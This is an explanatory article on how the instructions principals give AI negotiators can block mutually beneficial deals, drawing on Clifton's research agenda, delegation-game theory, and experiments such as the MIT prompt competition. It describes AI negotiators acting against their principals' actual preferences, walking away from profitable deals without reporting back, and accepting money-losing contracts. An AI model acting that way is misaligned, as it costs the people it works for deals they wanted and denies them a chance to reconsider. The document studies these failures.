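# Bargaining failures caused by the people who instruct AI negotiators

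## Bargaining through an AI agent and how agreement can fail

An AI negotiator is an AI agent that makes, accepts and refuses offers for a person or organisation, called the principal. The principal decides, more or less clearly, what a good deal would be and puts some of that into a mandate, which consists of the goals, limits and tactics it gives the AI negotiator. The AI negotiator uses the mandate to bargain with a counterpart, who may be a human being or another AI negotiator with its own principal. Even when the AI negotiator follows the mandate perfectly, the mandate can block a deal that both principals would have preferred to no deal.

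Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Automation also lets firms bargain with suppliers that would be unprofitable to approach individually, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models, raises the concern that a systematic error then repeats across all of those contracts. These systems vary in how much they may do alone. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes an adviser, which recommends moves, a coach, which comments on the user's own moves, and a delegate, which acts for the user without asking for approval at each step. Only the delegate is an AI negotiator in the full sense.

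Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that the company ran among its own staff in December 2025. The AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Their answers shaped the written instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals with one another without going back to their principals for approval. They closed 186 deals in the run that counted.

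### A car sale

Suppose a woman is selling a used car that a dealer will buy for $18,000, and a man who wants it can buy an equivalent car elsewhere for $22,000. These fallbacks are the disagreement outcome, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 18,000 over her fallback, and the buyer gains 22,000 − *p* over his. Both gains are positive at any price between $18,000 and $22,000, so this range is the bargaining zone, the set of deals that both sides prefer to the disagreement outcome. The gains always add up to $4,000, and the price determines only how the two sides split it. If the talks end in an impasse, meaning no deal, she sells to the dealer, he buys the other car for $22,000, and together they forgo the $4,000.

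An agreement is efficient if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. When price is the only issue, every price in the zone is efficient. But if the seller also has a set of winter tyres worth $100 to the seller and $500 to the buyer, a sale at $20,000 without the tyres is inefficient, because including them for an extra $300 would leave each side $200 better off. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word "conflict" for any inefficient outcome between parties whose interests partly overlap, which includes selling the car without the tyres, failing to sell it at all, and going to war.

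Bargaining can reach an impasse without any fault in the mandate. Suppose that the buyer can make one final offer and thinks the seller's fallback is equally likely to be $18,000 or $21,000. An offer just above $21,000 would succeed and gain him about $1,000. An offer just above $18,000 would gain him about $4,000 half the time, or $2,000 on average. He sensibly makes the low offer, but if her fallback is $21,000, the sale fails despite a bargaining zone of $1,000. Hammond and colleagues attribute such failures to strategic incentives rather than lack of skill, and conclude that general advances in AI may not remove them by default. Blaming an impasse on the instructions therefore requires showing that a different mandate, written with the same knowledge, would have served the principal better.

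### Why Clifton expects overseers to bargain badly

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, Jesse Clifton raised the problem for AI systems far more powerful than a purchasing agent. The agenda concerns AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and the catastrophes that could follow if such systems, or the people who use them, fail to cooperate.

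Clifton looks for "peaceful bargaining strategies", which are sets of strategies, one for each player, that avoid destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to fighting. Such strategies may well exist, but he doubts whether anyone will use them by default. One reason is that humans who remain in control may dictate how their AI systems bargain, and he does not expect them to use rational bargaining strategies systematically. His other reasons don't depend on human overseers. Training that resembles evolution could give even fairly independent systems human-like bargaining habits, and perfectly rational agents can settle on incompatible solutions when a game has several.

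Clifton's evidence about people comes from behavioural game theory, the experimental study of how people play games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this should offer as little as possible. This is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. But in a 2004 meta-analysis of 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Clifton points out that responders who reject an unfair split are carrying out a threat at their own expense, which a purely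 self-interested player would never do in a single encounter. Systems with humans in the loop might therefore carry out threats that the standard theory rules out.

Oosterbeek and colleagues also found fewer rejections when the sum was larger, so this evidence gives weaker support to an argument about the highest stakes imaginable. Clifton himself lists sensitivity to stakes among his open questions. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024), responders often reject offers below 40%, but they do so significantly less when they believe that a computer made the offer. It is unclear whether a manager who writes a mandate for use against another firm's AI negotiator pictures a person or a machine on the other side.

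Whether these rejections are irrational is also disputed. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) contrasts the view that anger overrides people's interests with the view that people reject offers because they want to punish bad behaviour or prefer equal outcomes, in which case rejecting gets them what they want. Its findings favour the second view. This matters for AI negotiators because the bargaining zone depends on what the principal prefers, not on money alone. If a principal truly prefers nothing to a 20% share, a 20% offer lies outside the zone, and an AI negotiator that rejects it has done its job. Only rejections that go against a person's considered preferences support Clifton's premise, so the paper's findings weaken the ultimatum game as evidence for it.

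Clifton's other behavioural reason is that people often settle on divisions different from those game theorists recommend. The two standard recommendations are the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In the car sale, that product is (*p* − 18,000)(22,000 − *p*), which is largest at a price of $20,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Each side could have gained at most $4,000, so the price is again $20,000.

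The two solutions can give different prices, however. Suppose that the website on which the parties meet forbids prices above $20,500. The Nash price is still $20,000. But the seller can now gain at most $2,500, while the buyer can still gain up to $4,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum gain, which now means a price of about $19,540. Both prices are defensible. Departing from either formula does no harm in itself if both sides depart in the same direction, but it is dangerous for the two sides to hold to different standards. Clifton calls one of his own proposals, a single take-it-or-leave-it split, brittle because it fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions.

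Human habits may sometimes even help. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people appeared to trade by unwritten fairness rules, while statistical agents that maximised surplus were often rejected. Clifton's behavioural evidence bears mostly on the claim that overseers are not textbook bargainers, which is weaker than the claim that they will cause more impasses than textbook bargainers would.

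### From the overseer to the machine

A human habit can do damage only if it reaches the AI system. Clifton names three techniques through which an AI may get its aims from people. An approval-directed agent tries to maximise the approval scores a person gives it. An imitating agent tries to behave like a demonstrator. Under preference inference, the agent tries to work out the goal behind a demonstrator's behaviour and then pursues that goal.

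A seller who has always walked out on buyers whose opening offer insulted her can pass that habit on to an AI agent in several ways. An approval-directed agent will learn to walk out if she praises it for doing so, and an imitating agent will copy her. An agent that infers her preferences is less predictable, because her record fits at least two explanations: she dislikes insults, or she values the car at well over $18,000. If the agent wrongly infers the high valuation, it will refuse polite offers that she would have taken. Written instructions, as in Project Deal, are a more direct route than any of these. The agenda's nearest equivalent is a hypothetical manual for the human overseers of AI delegates, to which Clifton suggests adding advice on rational crisis bargaining as a possible remedy.

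### Why the stakes may grow

Clifton writes that losses from inefficient bargaining may increase massively as the actors become more capable. He also expects AI to change bargaining by altering agents' ability to make credible commitments (promises or threats the other side has reason to believe), modify themselves or build successors, and model one another.

An example that Clifton takes from the political scientist Robert Powell shows how much a failed agreement can destroy. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. If they fight, the first wins with probability *p* and each loses *c* either way, so fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to the first and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. Clifton uses the case to argue that even an indivisible territory need not cause a war, because the countries could award it by a random draw from a simulated war that both trust and avoid the losses of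 fighting. If they can divide the territory, the case has the same structure as the car sale. Any division that gives the first country between *pd* − *c* and *pd* + *c* is better for both than fighting. With *d* = 100, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 10, that range is 50 to 70, and a war destroys 20. If more powerful weapons raise *c* to 25, the range widens to 35 to 85, and a war destroys 50.

Greater capability could make bargaining failures rarer as well as worse, because higher costs of failure also widen the bargaining zone, which ought to make agreement easier to find. Clifton reports a similar result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. When two countries have private information about their strength but know the costs of war, and certain other assumptions hold, a peaceful settlement exists if and only if those costs are large enough. Clifton's agenda does not settle which effect would be larger.

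Clifton poses research questions and reports no experiments on how overseers' instructions affect bargaining between AI systems. He also does not list the ways instructions can spoil a deal. Dividing them into mandates that misstate what the principal wants, mandates that demand too much, and commitments made too early (his "commitment races") brings together concerns he raises separately in his discussions of strategy, credibility, peaceful bargaining and humans in the loop.

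### Obedient agents and failed deals

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows why bargaining can fail even when AI agents do what their principals want. In a delegation game, the agents make all the moves, and those moves determine one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. A failure of control occurs when an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences, either because it has different aims or because it is not competent enough to satisfy those preferences. A failure of cooperation occurs when the agents work badly together, which can happen even if each serves its own principal well.

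Their example is a pair of driverless cars, each of which must choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but if both choose the same road congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The cars' payoffs, with the first car's given first, are these:

| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beachfront |
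|---|---|---|
| **First car takes autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If a car takes the autobahn when its passenger wanted the scenic route, that is a failure of control. But passengers can also do worse than they need to when both cars serve them faithfully. Suppose the passengers' payoffs are exactly those in the table. The autobahn is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had instead tossed a coin for the autobahn and sent the loser along the beach, each passenger's expected payoff would have been 4.

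Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost total. They measure the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have reached and the one they got, as a share of the range from worst to ideal. That share can be arbitrarily close to 1 even if every agent shares its principal's preferences perfectly and always makes its best reply, and the game has only one equilibrium. For example, suppose two agents can each concede or hold firm. If both concede, each principal gets 100. If only one holds firm, its principal gets 101 and the other loses 1. If both hold firm, neither principal gets anything. Whatever the other agent does, holding firm earns an agent's principal 1 more than conceding. Both agents therefore hold firm, and the principals forgo an average payoff of 100 out of a possible range of 102, from -1 to 101.

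This proves that such games exist but doesn't show how often real negotiations resemble them. Two agents who could sign a binding contract to concede together would avoid the failure in this one. The framework allows for such contracts, since Sourbut and colleagues count commitments, communication and institutions among the ways agents can cooperate better. If the agents are perfectly capable, individually and together, and perfectly aligned with their principals, the outcome is efficient for the principals.

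Alignment in this sense means sharing the principal's preferences, which is different from following the principal's instructions. In the earlier example of the car and the website with its price cap, the seller has read that $20,000 is the fair price and tells her AI negotiator to accept nothing less. The buyer has arrived at $19,540 by the other method and forbids his to pay more. Each would rather trade at $19,800 than not trade, since that price would leave her $1,800 better off and him $2,200 better off, but neither put this in the mandate. Both AI negotiators follow their instructions exactly, so they can't agree on a price and the car goes to the dealer. By the standard of Sourbut and colleagues, this is a failure of control because each agent acted against its principal's preferences, even though neither broke an instruction. Two people haggling in person might have noticed that they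 were $460 apart and reconsidered. An AI negotiator with a fixed limit and no duty to report back before it walks away gives its principal no chance to reconsider.

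## Instructions that leave out or misstate what the principal wants

The seller who forbade her AI negotiator to accept less than $20,000 gave it the wrong limit, because she would have taken anything above $18,000. A wrong limit does not always block a deal. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,600 for a one-month let and the landlord would take $1,500 or more, which leaves a bargaining zone of $100. If the tenant misjudges his budget and gives his AI negotiator a maximum of $1,550, the two sides can still agree on a price between $1,500 and $1,550. If he gives it $1,450, they cannot agree. Errors on the two sides add up. If the tenant understates his maximum by $60 and the landlord overstates her minimum by $60, they will reach an impasse, though neither error alone would have caused one. A mistake in the other direction can produce a deal that is worse than none. If the tenant states a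 maximum of $1,700, his AI negotiator might agree to $1,650, which is $50 more than the flat is worth to him.

### An issue missing from the mandate

A mandate can have every number right and still block a deal because it leaves out something the two sides could have traded. Suppose now that the tenant would pay at most $1,400 for the month and the landlord still wants at least $1,500. On rent alone there is no bargaining zone. But moving in a few days early would save the tenant $600 in hotel bills and cost the landlord only $200. With early move-in included, the tenant would pay up to $2,000 and the landlord would accept $1,700 or more. Any rent between those amounts leaves both better off, by $300 in total.

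An AI negotiator with instructions only about rent will never find this deal. It compares $1,400 with $1,500 and correctly concludes that the two sides can't agree. Mentioning the date doesn't help much if only one principal does it. The tenant's AI negotiator may propose early move-in, but the landlord's has no instructions about dates or what the concession costs. It may refuse, or it may treat the early start as free and accept $1,550, which leaves the landlord $150 worse off than no deal.

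Adding the missing issue also fails if the old limit stays in place. Every workable rent is at least $1,700, so a tenant who asks for early move-in but keeps his $1,400 maximum still rules out every deal. His true maximum is $1,400 without early move-in and $2,000 with it. With ten such yes-or-no issues, there are 1,024 possible packages, each with its own limit. If the value of each issue doesn't depend on the others, the principal needs only eleven numbers (a base price and an adjustment for each issue), but most people wouldn't think to write down even that many.

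### What happens when everyone has the same goal

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, tested how much the wording of instructions matters when the people writing them all want the same thing. Each participant wrote one prompt for an AI buyer and one for an AI seller bargaining over a used Toyota Camry. The fallbacks were the same as in the earlier car sale, $18,000 for the seller and $22,000 for the buyer, but the prompts had to work as a "strategic playbook" for a range of possible values. Before submitting, participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run unlimited practice negotiations.

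Each participant's bonus depended on the average surplus their two agents won, with an impasse counting as zero, so everyone had the same reason to maximise surplus, whatever their own tastes. A comparison group bargained over the same car in real time without AI agents. According to eLLMo's summary, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, 299 people wrote prompts and 304 bargained for themselves. eLLMo sells simulated buyers, so it has an interest in the result. All the agents ran on the same model and competed in a round-robin tournament, with up to 12 rounds per negotiation.

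The results varied widely, with spikes at zero and at an even split. If anything, they varied more than those of the human negotiations. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher and that the share of even splits was about 14%, compared with 35% among the human pairs.

Pairing each agent with many counterparts showed that results varied with who had written the prompt, although some of this variation could be chance, since a language model can behave differently when given the same prompt twice. According to notes on a talk that Imas gave in January 2026, posted by Bronevetsky (2026) under the title *Agentic Interactions*, who wrote the prompt accounted for 73% of the variation. Differences between the prompts, measured by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, accounted for 63%. The writers' measured characteristics, including demographics, negotiating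 experience and behaviour in other games, accounted for about 17%. These figures overlap and should not be added together, because a writer's characteristics can affect the result only through the prompt. They imply that most of the differences between writers came from something the researchers had not measured directly.

The agents had no information about who had written their prompts, yet the writer's gender still predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from the human negotiations. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own objective. Imas and colleagues report that switching to better models made little difference, though they compared only models available by January 2026. Bronevetsky's notes suggest that training agents specifically in negotiation could reduce the variation,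 since they would then attend more to the principal's goals and less to the principal's wording.

The experiment gives strong evidence that instructions affect who gets the money, but much weaker evidence about lost deals. Price was the only issue, so every sale created the same $4,000 of surplus and no participant could have forgotten a useful trade such as an early move-in. A prompt that states the goal correctly can also do badly because its author chose poor tactics.

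A seller gets zero surplus from an impasse, but also from a sale at $18,000, in which the buyer gets the whole $4,000. The spike at zero therefore does not show how often the agents failed to agree, which is the figure that matters here. eLLMo reports that the seller got almost none of the surplus in a meaningful share of negotiations, which suggests that at least part of the spike consists of very one-sided sales.

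Bronevetsky's notes give a prompt with a strict minimum or maximum price as an example of a bad prompt, and one that describes the overall goals and strategy as an example of a good one. These examples were part of the set-up, not a result, so it would be a mistake to cite the study as finding that strict price limits are harmful. If participants followed the examples, they probably wrote fewer rigid limits than they otherwise would have, and the experiment may understate how often wrong limits block deals.

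### Specification hazard

When one person hires another, the classic worry in economics is moral hazard, meaning that the hired person may secretly make less effort than the employer is paying for. An employer can offer a human negotiator a commission, which gives the negotiator a reason to get a good price even in situations the contract doesn't mention. An AI negotiator earns no commission, so the principal has to rely on the mandate, which can't cover every contingency. Where the mandate leaves gaps, the AI's behavior depends on an objective that came out of its training and that the principal can't inspect. Imas and colleagues call the resulting risk "specification hazard" and expect results to depend less on incentives and more on whether the agent's objective matches the principal's.

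In the rent example, the tenant's side asks for early move-in, but the landlord's instructions don't mention dates. Her AI negotiator might refuse, ask her, or agree without getting anything in return, depending on the model, and she may not find out which until the deal is done. eLLMo describes a simpler case, in which a seller's agent is told to "get the best deal possible" and might interpret this as avoiding conflict or closing in the fewest rounds.

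Even a correct limit can have effects the principal didn't intend. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI buyers negotiate with AI sellers for consumer products. Each buyer had a budget and instructions to get the lowest possible price. Buyers compromised more readily when the budget was high and obtained significantly larger discounts on the same products when it was low. A shopper who states an honest maximum probably means only that the agent must not exceed it, but these agents behaved as if it also indicated how hard to bargain.

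Practice runs show a principal how the agent fills gaps in its instructions, but they help only with the gaps that come up in practice. Participants in the car experiment could do as many practice runs as they liked and still got very different results.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Another remedy is to rely less on what principals write and more on what they do. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 267 people in the United States. Participants chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote a prompt describing how they liked to choose. One AI agent received the choices and another received the prompt. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to predict what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Participants had a reason to write good prompts because the agents'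 choices could determine their bonus.

The agent with the past choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 71% for the agent with the prompt and 65% for an agent with no information about the person. The past choices therefore added 9 percentage points and the prompts added 6. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard theory, but not if they came from easy questions.

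Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Their evidence is that an agent reached 73% when Claude wrote its prompt from the person's choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. The improvement depends on which model writes the prompt, since prompts by GPT-5.4 did no better than the human ones.

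People whose choices departed further from standard theory were harder to predict, especially from their prompts. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Expected utility theory rules this out, because the second pair only divides both chances of winning by four. Each such pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given the person's prompt and 2.6 points for the agent given the person's choices. This may be because these people have more complicated preferences, which they can act on without being able to describe.

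Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. The choices worked better for 46% of them, the prompt worked better for 28%, and the rest got the same accuracy from both. Among those for whom accuracy differed, only 56% picked the more accurate agent when asked which should choose for them, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. This is a problem for any remedy that lets principals decide how to instruct their AI negotiators.

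Participants in the experiment did not bargain. Each chose alone between lotteries whose terms were all on the screen, so the experiment tested whether people can describe a trade-off between risk and reward, but not whether they forget an issue altogether. Past choices may also be less informative in a negotiation. People have little reason to pick a lottery they don't want, but a landlord may turn down an acceptable rent in the hope of a better offer. An AI negotiator that learned from her refusals could overestimate the lowest rent she would accept, even if nobody had written a wrong limit into its instructions.

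A principal could give a model both a prompt and a record of choices, but the two may conflict. When they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Whether the prompt or the record guides the decision therefore depends partly on which model the principal uses.

### Keeping a person in the loop

Zhu et al. provide evidence on the drawbacks of letting the principal check each move, which seems a natural response when the mandate may be incomplete. Their 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips whose values differed between players. Each player knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the game picked one of them at random to make the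 trade.

Each participant played three games, one with an AI adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate, and could ignore the AI on any turn. All three assistants used the same underlying model. Participants most often preferred the adviser (44%), and only 19% preferred the delegate. But only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total surplus. The study also estimates that participants who used the delegate gained about 1.5 times the average gain from having access to it, though it treats this individual benefit as suggestive.

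Zhu et al. attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that human judgement lowered the surplus. The AI's proposals created more joint surplus than manual ones in every game, but participants with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them and went back to the kinds of trade that people make unaided.

However, surplus in this game includes only the chip values that the experimenters assigned. A player who would give up some money for a more equal trade has a preference that the score leaves out, so she may be getting what she wants when she overrides the AI. An experiment by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) makes this plausible. It compared 216 people with AI agents in multi-player bargaining games. The people proposed trades that were consistent with norms of fairness, even though other players were more likely to reject them. If the players value fairness for its own sake,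 they haven't misstated anything, and the mistake is to treat surplus as a full measure of what they want.

The design of the chip game makes this defence less convincing. Since the values were private, players couldn't see what a trade was worth to anyone else. Trading five chips for five looks equal but may give one side nearly all the gain, so players who wanted equal gains had no reliable way to get them by overriding the AI. The delegates also raised the surplus of unassisted counterparts by 21.6%, so players weren't, on average, protecting others from exploitation when they rejected the AI's ideas. Still, some players may have valued trades that looked fair, or making their own decisions. An experiment would help to separate these motives from error if it showed players everyone's gains and let them choose between a larger total and a more even split.

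The chip game also can't show the main benefit of keeping a person involved, because the experimenters fixed what each chip was worth and players therefore had nothing they could forget to tell the AI. In the rent example, an adviser that recommended walking away at $1,400 would give the tenant a chance to remember the hotel bill, whereas a delegate would walk away. Zhu et al. suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts alone but the user has a short period to veto its move. This would help the tenant only if the veto covered decisions to end the talks as well as to accept an offer.

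### Errors that remain when the goal is correct

Better instructions would not remove every failure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between nine models, giving the agents the exact formulas for their profits. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, so impasse was rare when the goal was correct. But in 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. The strongest models also captured 98.9% of the available surplus before subtracting the cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. These results are consistent with the car experiment, where better models made little difference to how the two sides divided a fixed sum.

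The agents were also slow, averaging 2.98 rounds against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Under the study's assumptions about the cost of waiting, this delay used up 21–34% of the best possible surplus. When the researchers removed the cost of delay, the agents took even longer. Time may therefore be one of the easier issues to leave out of a mandate by accident. A firm that loses money every week without a contract, but doesn't tell its AI negotiator, should expect it to haggle for too long.

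For the weaker models, the study recommends an automatic check that a contract is profitable before the agent accepts it. The check depends on the figures the firm puts into it. If the landlord's check compares the rent with $1,500 and leaves out the $200 cost of an early start, it will approve the $1,550 deal, which loses her $150.

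## Hard-line instructions and the risk of no deal

A principal can also give her agent a false limit on purpose. The woman selling her car would take anything above $18,000, but she may tell her AI negotiator to refuse less than $21,000, hoping the buyer gives in. A hard-line mandate like this deliberately demands more, or concedes less, than the principal would accept. Better methods for finding out what she wants would not prevent it, because she knows what she wants and has chosen to instruct the agent otherwise.

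### Why send a tougher agent

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the classic explanation of where a price settles within the bargaining zone. At any price in the zone, at least one side would have conceded more if it had to, and the other side knows this. The zone alone therefore can't explain the final price, so Schelling looks to the bargainers' tactics.

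Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so is unconvincing because it is false, so he has to make it true. One way is to send an agent whom a board of directors has authorised to pay at most $16,000, when the board can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, she can only take the $16,000 or keep the house. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later note on the book, Schelling repeats the paradox behind the tactic: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

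Schelling says an agent can help because its instructions are hard to change, as in the house sale, or because it has incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than a motorist can because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. A retailer whose AI negotiator deals with thousands of suppliers could similarly argue that conceding to one supplier would cost it money with all the others.

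The other side must be able to see and understand the restriction, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The tactic also fails if the seller has already tied herself to $19,000. An AI negotiator can't easily show that it is restricted. It can write that it has no authority to go below $21,000, but so can one that has that authority. Unless the other side can check the mandate, the tough seller wins only if her agent holds out until the buyer's agent gives way.

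### The mandate game

Suppose that the seller and the buyer each choose between two mandates without seeing the other's choice. The moderate mandate is to aim for $20,000 but accept any gain. The hard mandate sets a floor of $21,000 for the seller or a ceiling of $19,000 for the buyer. If both are moderate, the car sells for $20,000. If only the seller is hard, her agent refuses everything below $21,000, and the buyer's agent eventually pays that, since a gain of $1,000 is better than nothing. If both are hard, no price satisfies both agents. The gains in thousands of dollars, with the seller's first, are these:

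| | Buyer moderate | Buyer hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller moderate** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Seller hard** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Schelling's essay describes a similar case in which two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. In Chicken, a hard mandate is better only against a moderate one, whereas in the earlier game, in which two agents could concede or hold firm, holding firm was better whatever the other side did. A seller who knew the buyer's mandate was hard would do best to choose a moderate mandate and take her $1,000.

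The game has two equilibria in which one side is hard and the other moderate. Both are efficient, but each side prefers the one in which it is the hard side, and nothing in the game determines which they will reach. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that the buyer's mandate is hard. A moderate mandate then earns the seller 2(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 2 − *q* on average, and a hard one earns her 3(1 − *q*). She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at *q* = ½. The same calculation applies to the buyer. Each side is therefore hard half the time, so both are hard in a quarter of all talks, and those talks fail. Each side expects to gain $1,500, compared with $2,000 if both were always moderate.

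The numbers are the same in a large market where nobody tosses a coin, but half the sellers and half the buyers give hard mandates and strangers meet at random. No principal in that market is being foolish, because none could do better by changing only his own mandate, and they would have to change together to improve their results.

More extreme limits make the result worse. With a hard floor of $20,500 and a hard ceiling of $19,500, each side sets a hard mandate a quarter of the time, one negotiation in sixteen fails, and each side expects $1,875. With a floor of $21,500 and a ceiling of $18,500, each side sets a hard mandate three quarters of the time, nine in sixteen negotiations fail, and each side expects $875. A side with a more extreme mandate gains more from a moderate counterpart, so moderation is equally attractive only when the risk of meeting another hard mandate is higher.

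All of this assumes that a moderate agent always gives way. But it may sometimes walk out on a tough counterpart, even when the deal would be profitable. If it does so more than a third of the time, a hard mandate earns less than $2,000 on average against a moderate one, and a moderate mandate would earn more. Moderation is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and the game is no longer Chicken. It is therefore important for experiments to measure how often AI negotiators walk out on tough counterparts.

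### Mandates that both sides can see

Delegation can also help the two sides agree. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, study games in which each player signs a contract with an agent who then plays for him. They show that every efficient outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with agents. They demonstrate this with two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce.

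The car sale shows how visible mandates might support a deal. Suppose both principals publish binding mandates, and the seller's floor is $20,000. The buyer would lose the car if he set his ceiling below $20,000, so he does best to set it at $20,000 or more. If he sets it at exactly $20,000, the seller can't gain by raising her floor. The car sells, and neither principal wants to change their mandate.

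The result depends on the contracts being common knowledge, meaning that each side knows both contracts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The contracts must also be binding, since a published floor doesn't commit a seller who can privately replace it. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* relaxes this requirement somewhat for a similar pair of firms, whose owners can renegotiate the contracts before they become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value and the firms can reach the highest joint profit, but many other equilibria are also possible.

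Even with full visibility, the principals have to settle on one efficient outcome. The argument for $20,000 works just as well for $21,000 or $18,500. If each side expects to get its preferred price, the seller may publish a floor of $21,000 and the buyer a ceiling of $19,000, which rules out a deal. Fershtman and colleagues show that delegation need not be wasteful, but their result doesn't mean that two strangers who write separate prompts should expect an efficient deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explores further options for principals who can coordinate their instructions.

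### The MIT negotiation competition

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran a competition in which 278 people each wrote a prompt meant to guide an AI negotiator in any role. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. MIT Sloan reports that the participants came from more than 40 countries. Nearly a third described their negotiating experience as considerable or extensive. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and was also told to forget what it had learned about negotiation and follow the participant's advice.

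In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations. The agents knew that an impasse would earn them nothing in the furniture sales and 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in the contract exercises.

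Between 25% and 37% of negotiations failed, depending on the exercise. Only about 1% failed in the supply-contract experiment described earlier, but the models and tasks differed, so we can learn little about the prompts from this comparison. Comparing agents within the competition is much more informative. One agent reached a deal in 39% of its rental negotiations and another in 87%, although both ran on the same model and faced almost exactly the same opponents. With 392 negotiations per agent in each exercise, chance would typically shift a deal rate by only two or three percentage points. The gap is therefore strong evidence that instructions can cause lost deals, which the car experiment by Imas and colleagues could not provide.

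To find out which instructions did so, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for warmth and dominance, each from 0 to 100. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, and dominance meant pressing one's own interests, for example by making ambitious opening offers or pointing to one's alternatives. One researcher scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and those scores largely agreed with GPT-4.5's. The table shows the direction of each statistically significant relationship, with a dash where there was none.

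| Exercise | Deal rate | Warmer prompt: deals | More dominant prompt: deals | Warmer prompt: own gain once a deal was made | More dominant prompt: own gain once a deal was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | more | – | lower | – |
| Used chair | 68% | more | – | – | higher |
| Employment contract | 69% | more | – | lower | higher |
| Rental contract | 63% | more | – | lower | – |

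Warm agents tended to give up a little in each deal but make up for it by closing more deals. In the rental exercise, a 50-point increase in warmth was associated with earning about 90 fewer points per completed deal, but about 226 more points per negotiation when failed negotiations were included. In the chair sale, a 50-point increase in dominance was associated with about $4 more per completed sale.

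The empty column for dominance and deals matters most for the mandate game. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, writes that aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but were more likely to reach an impasse. The figures link impasse much more clearly to a lack of warmth than to assertiveness. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations often failed, but a conversation may also run long because it is failing.

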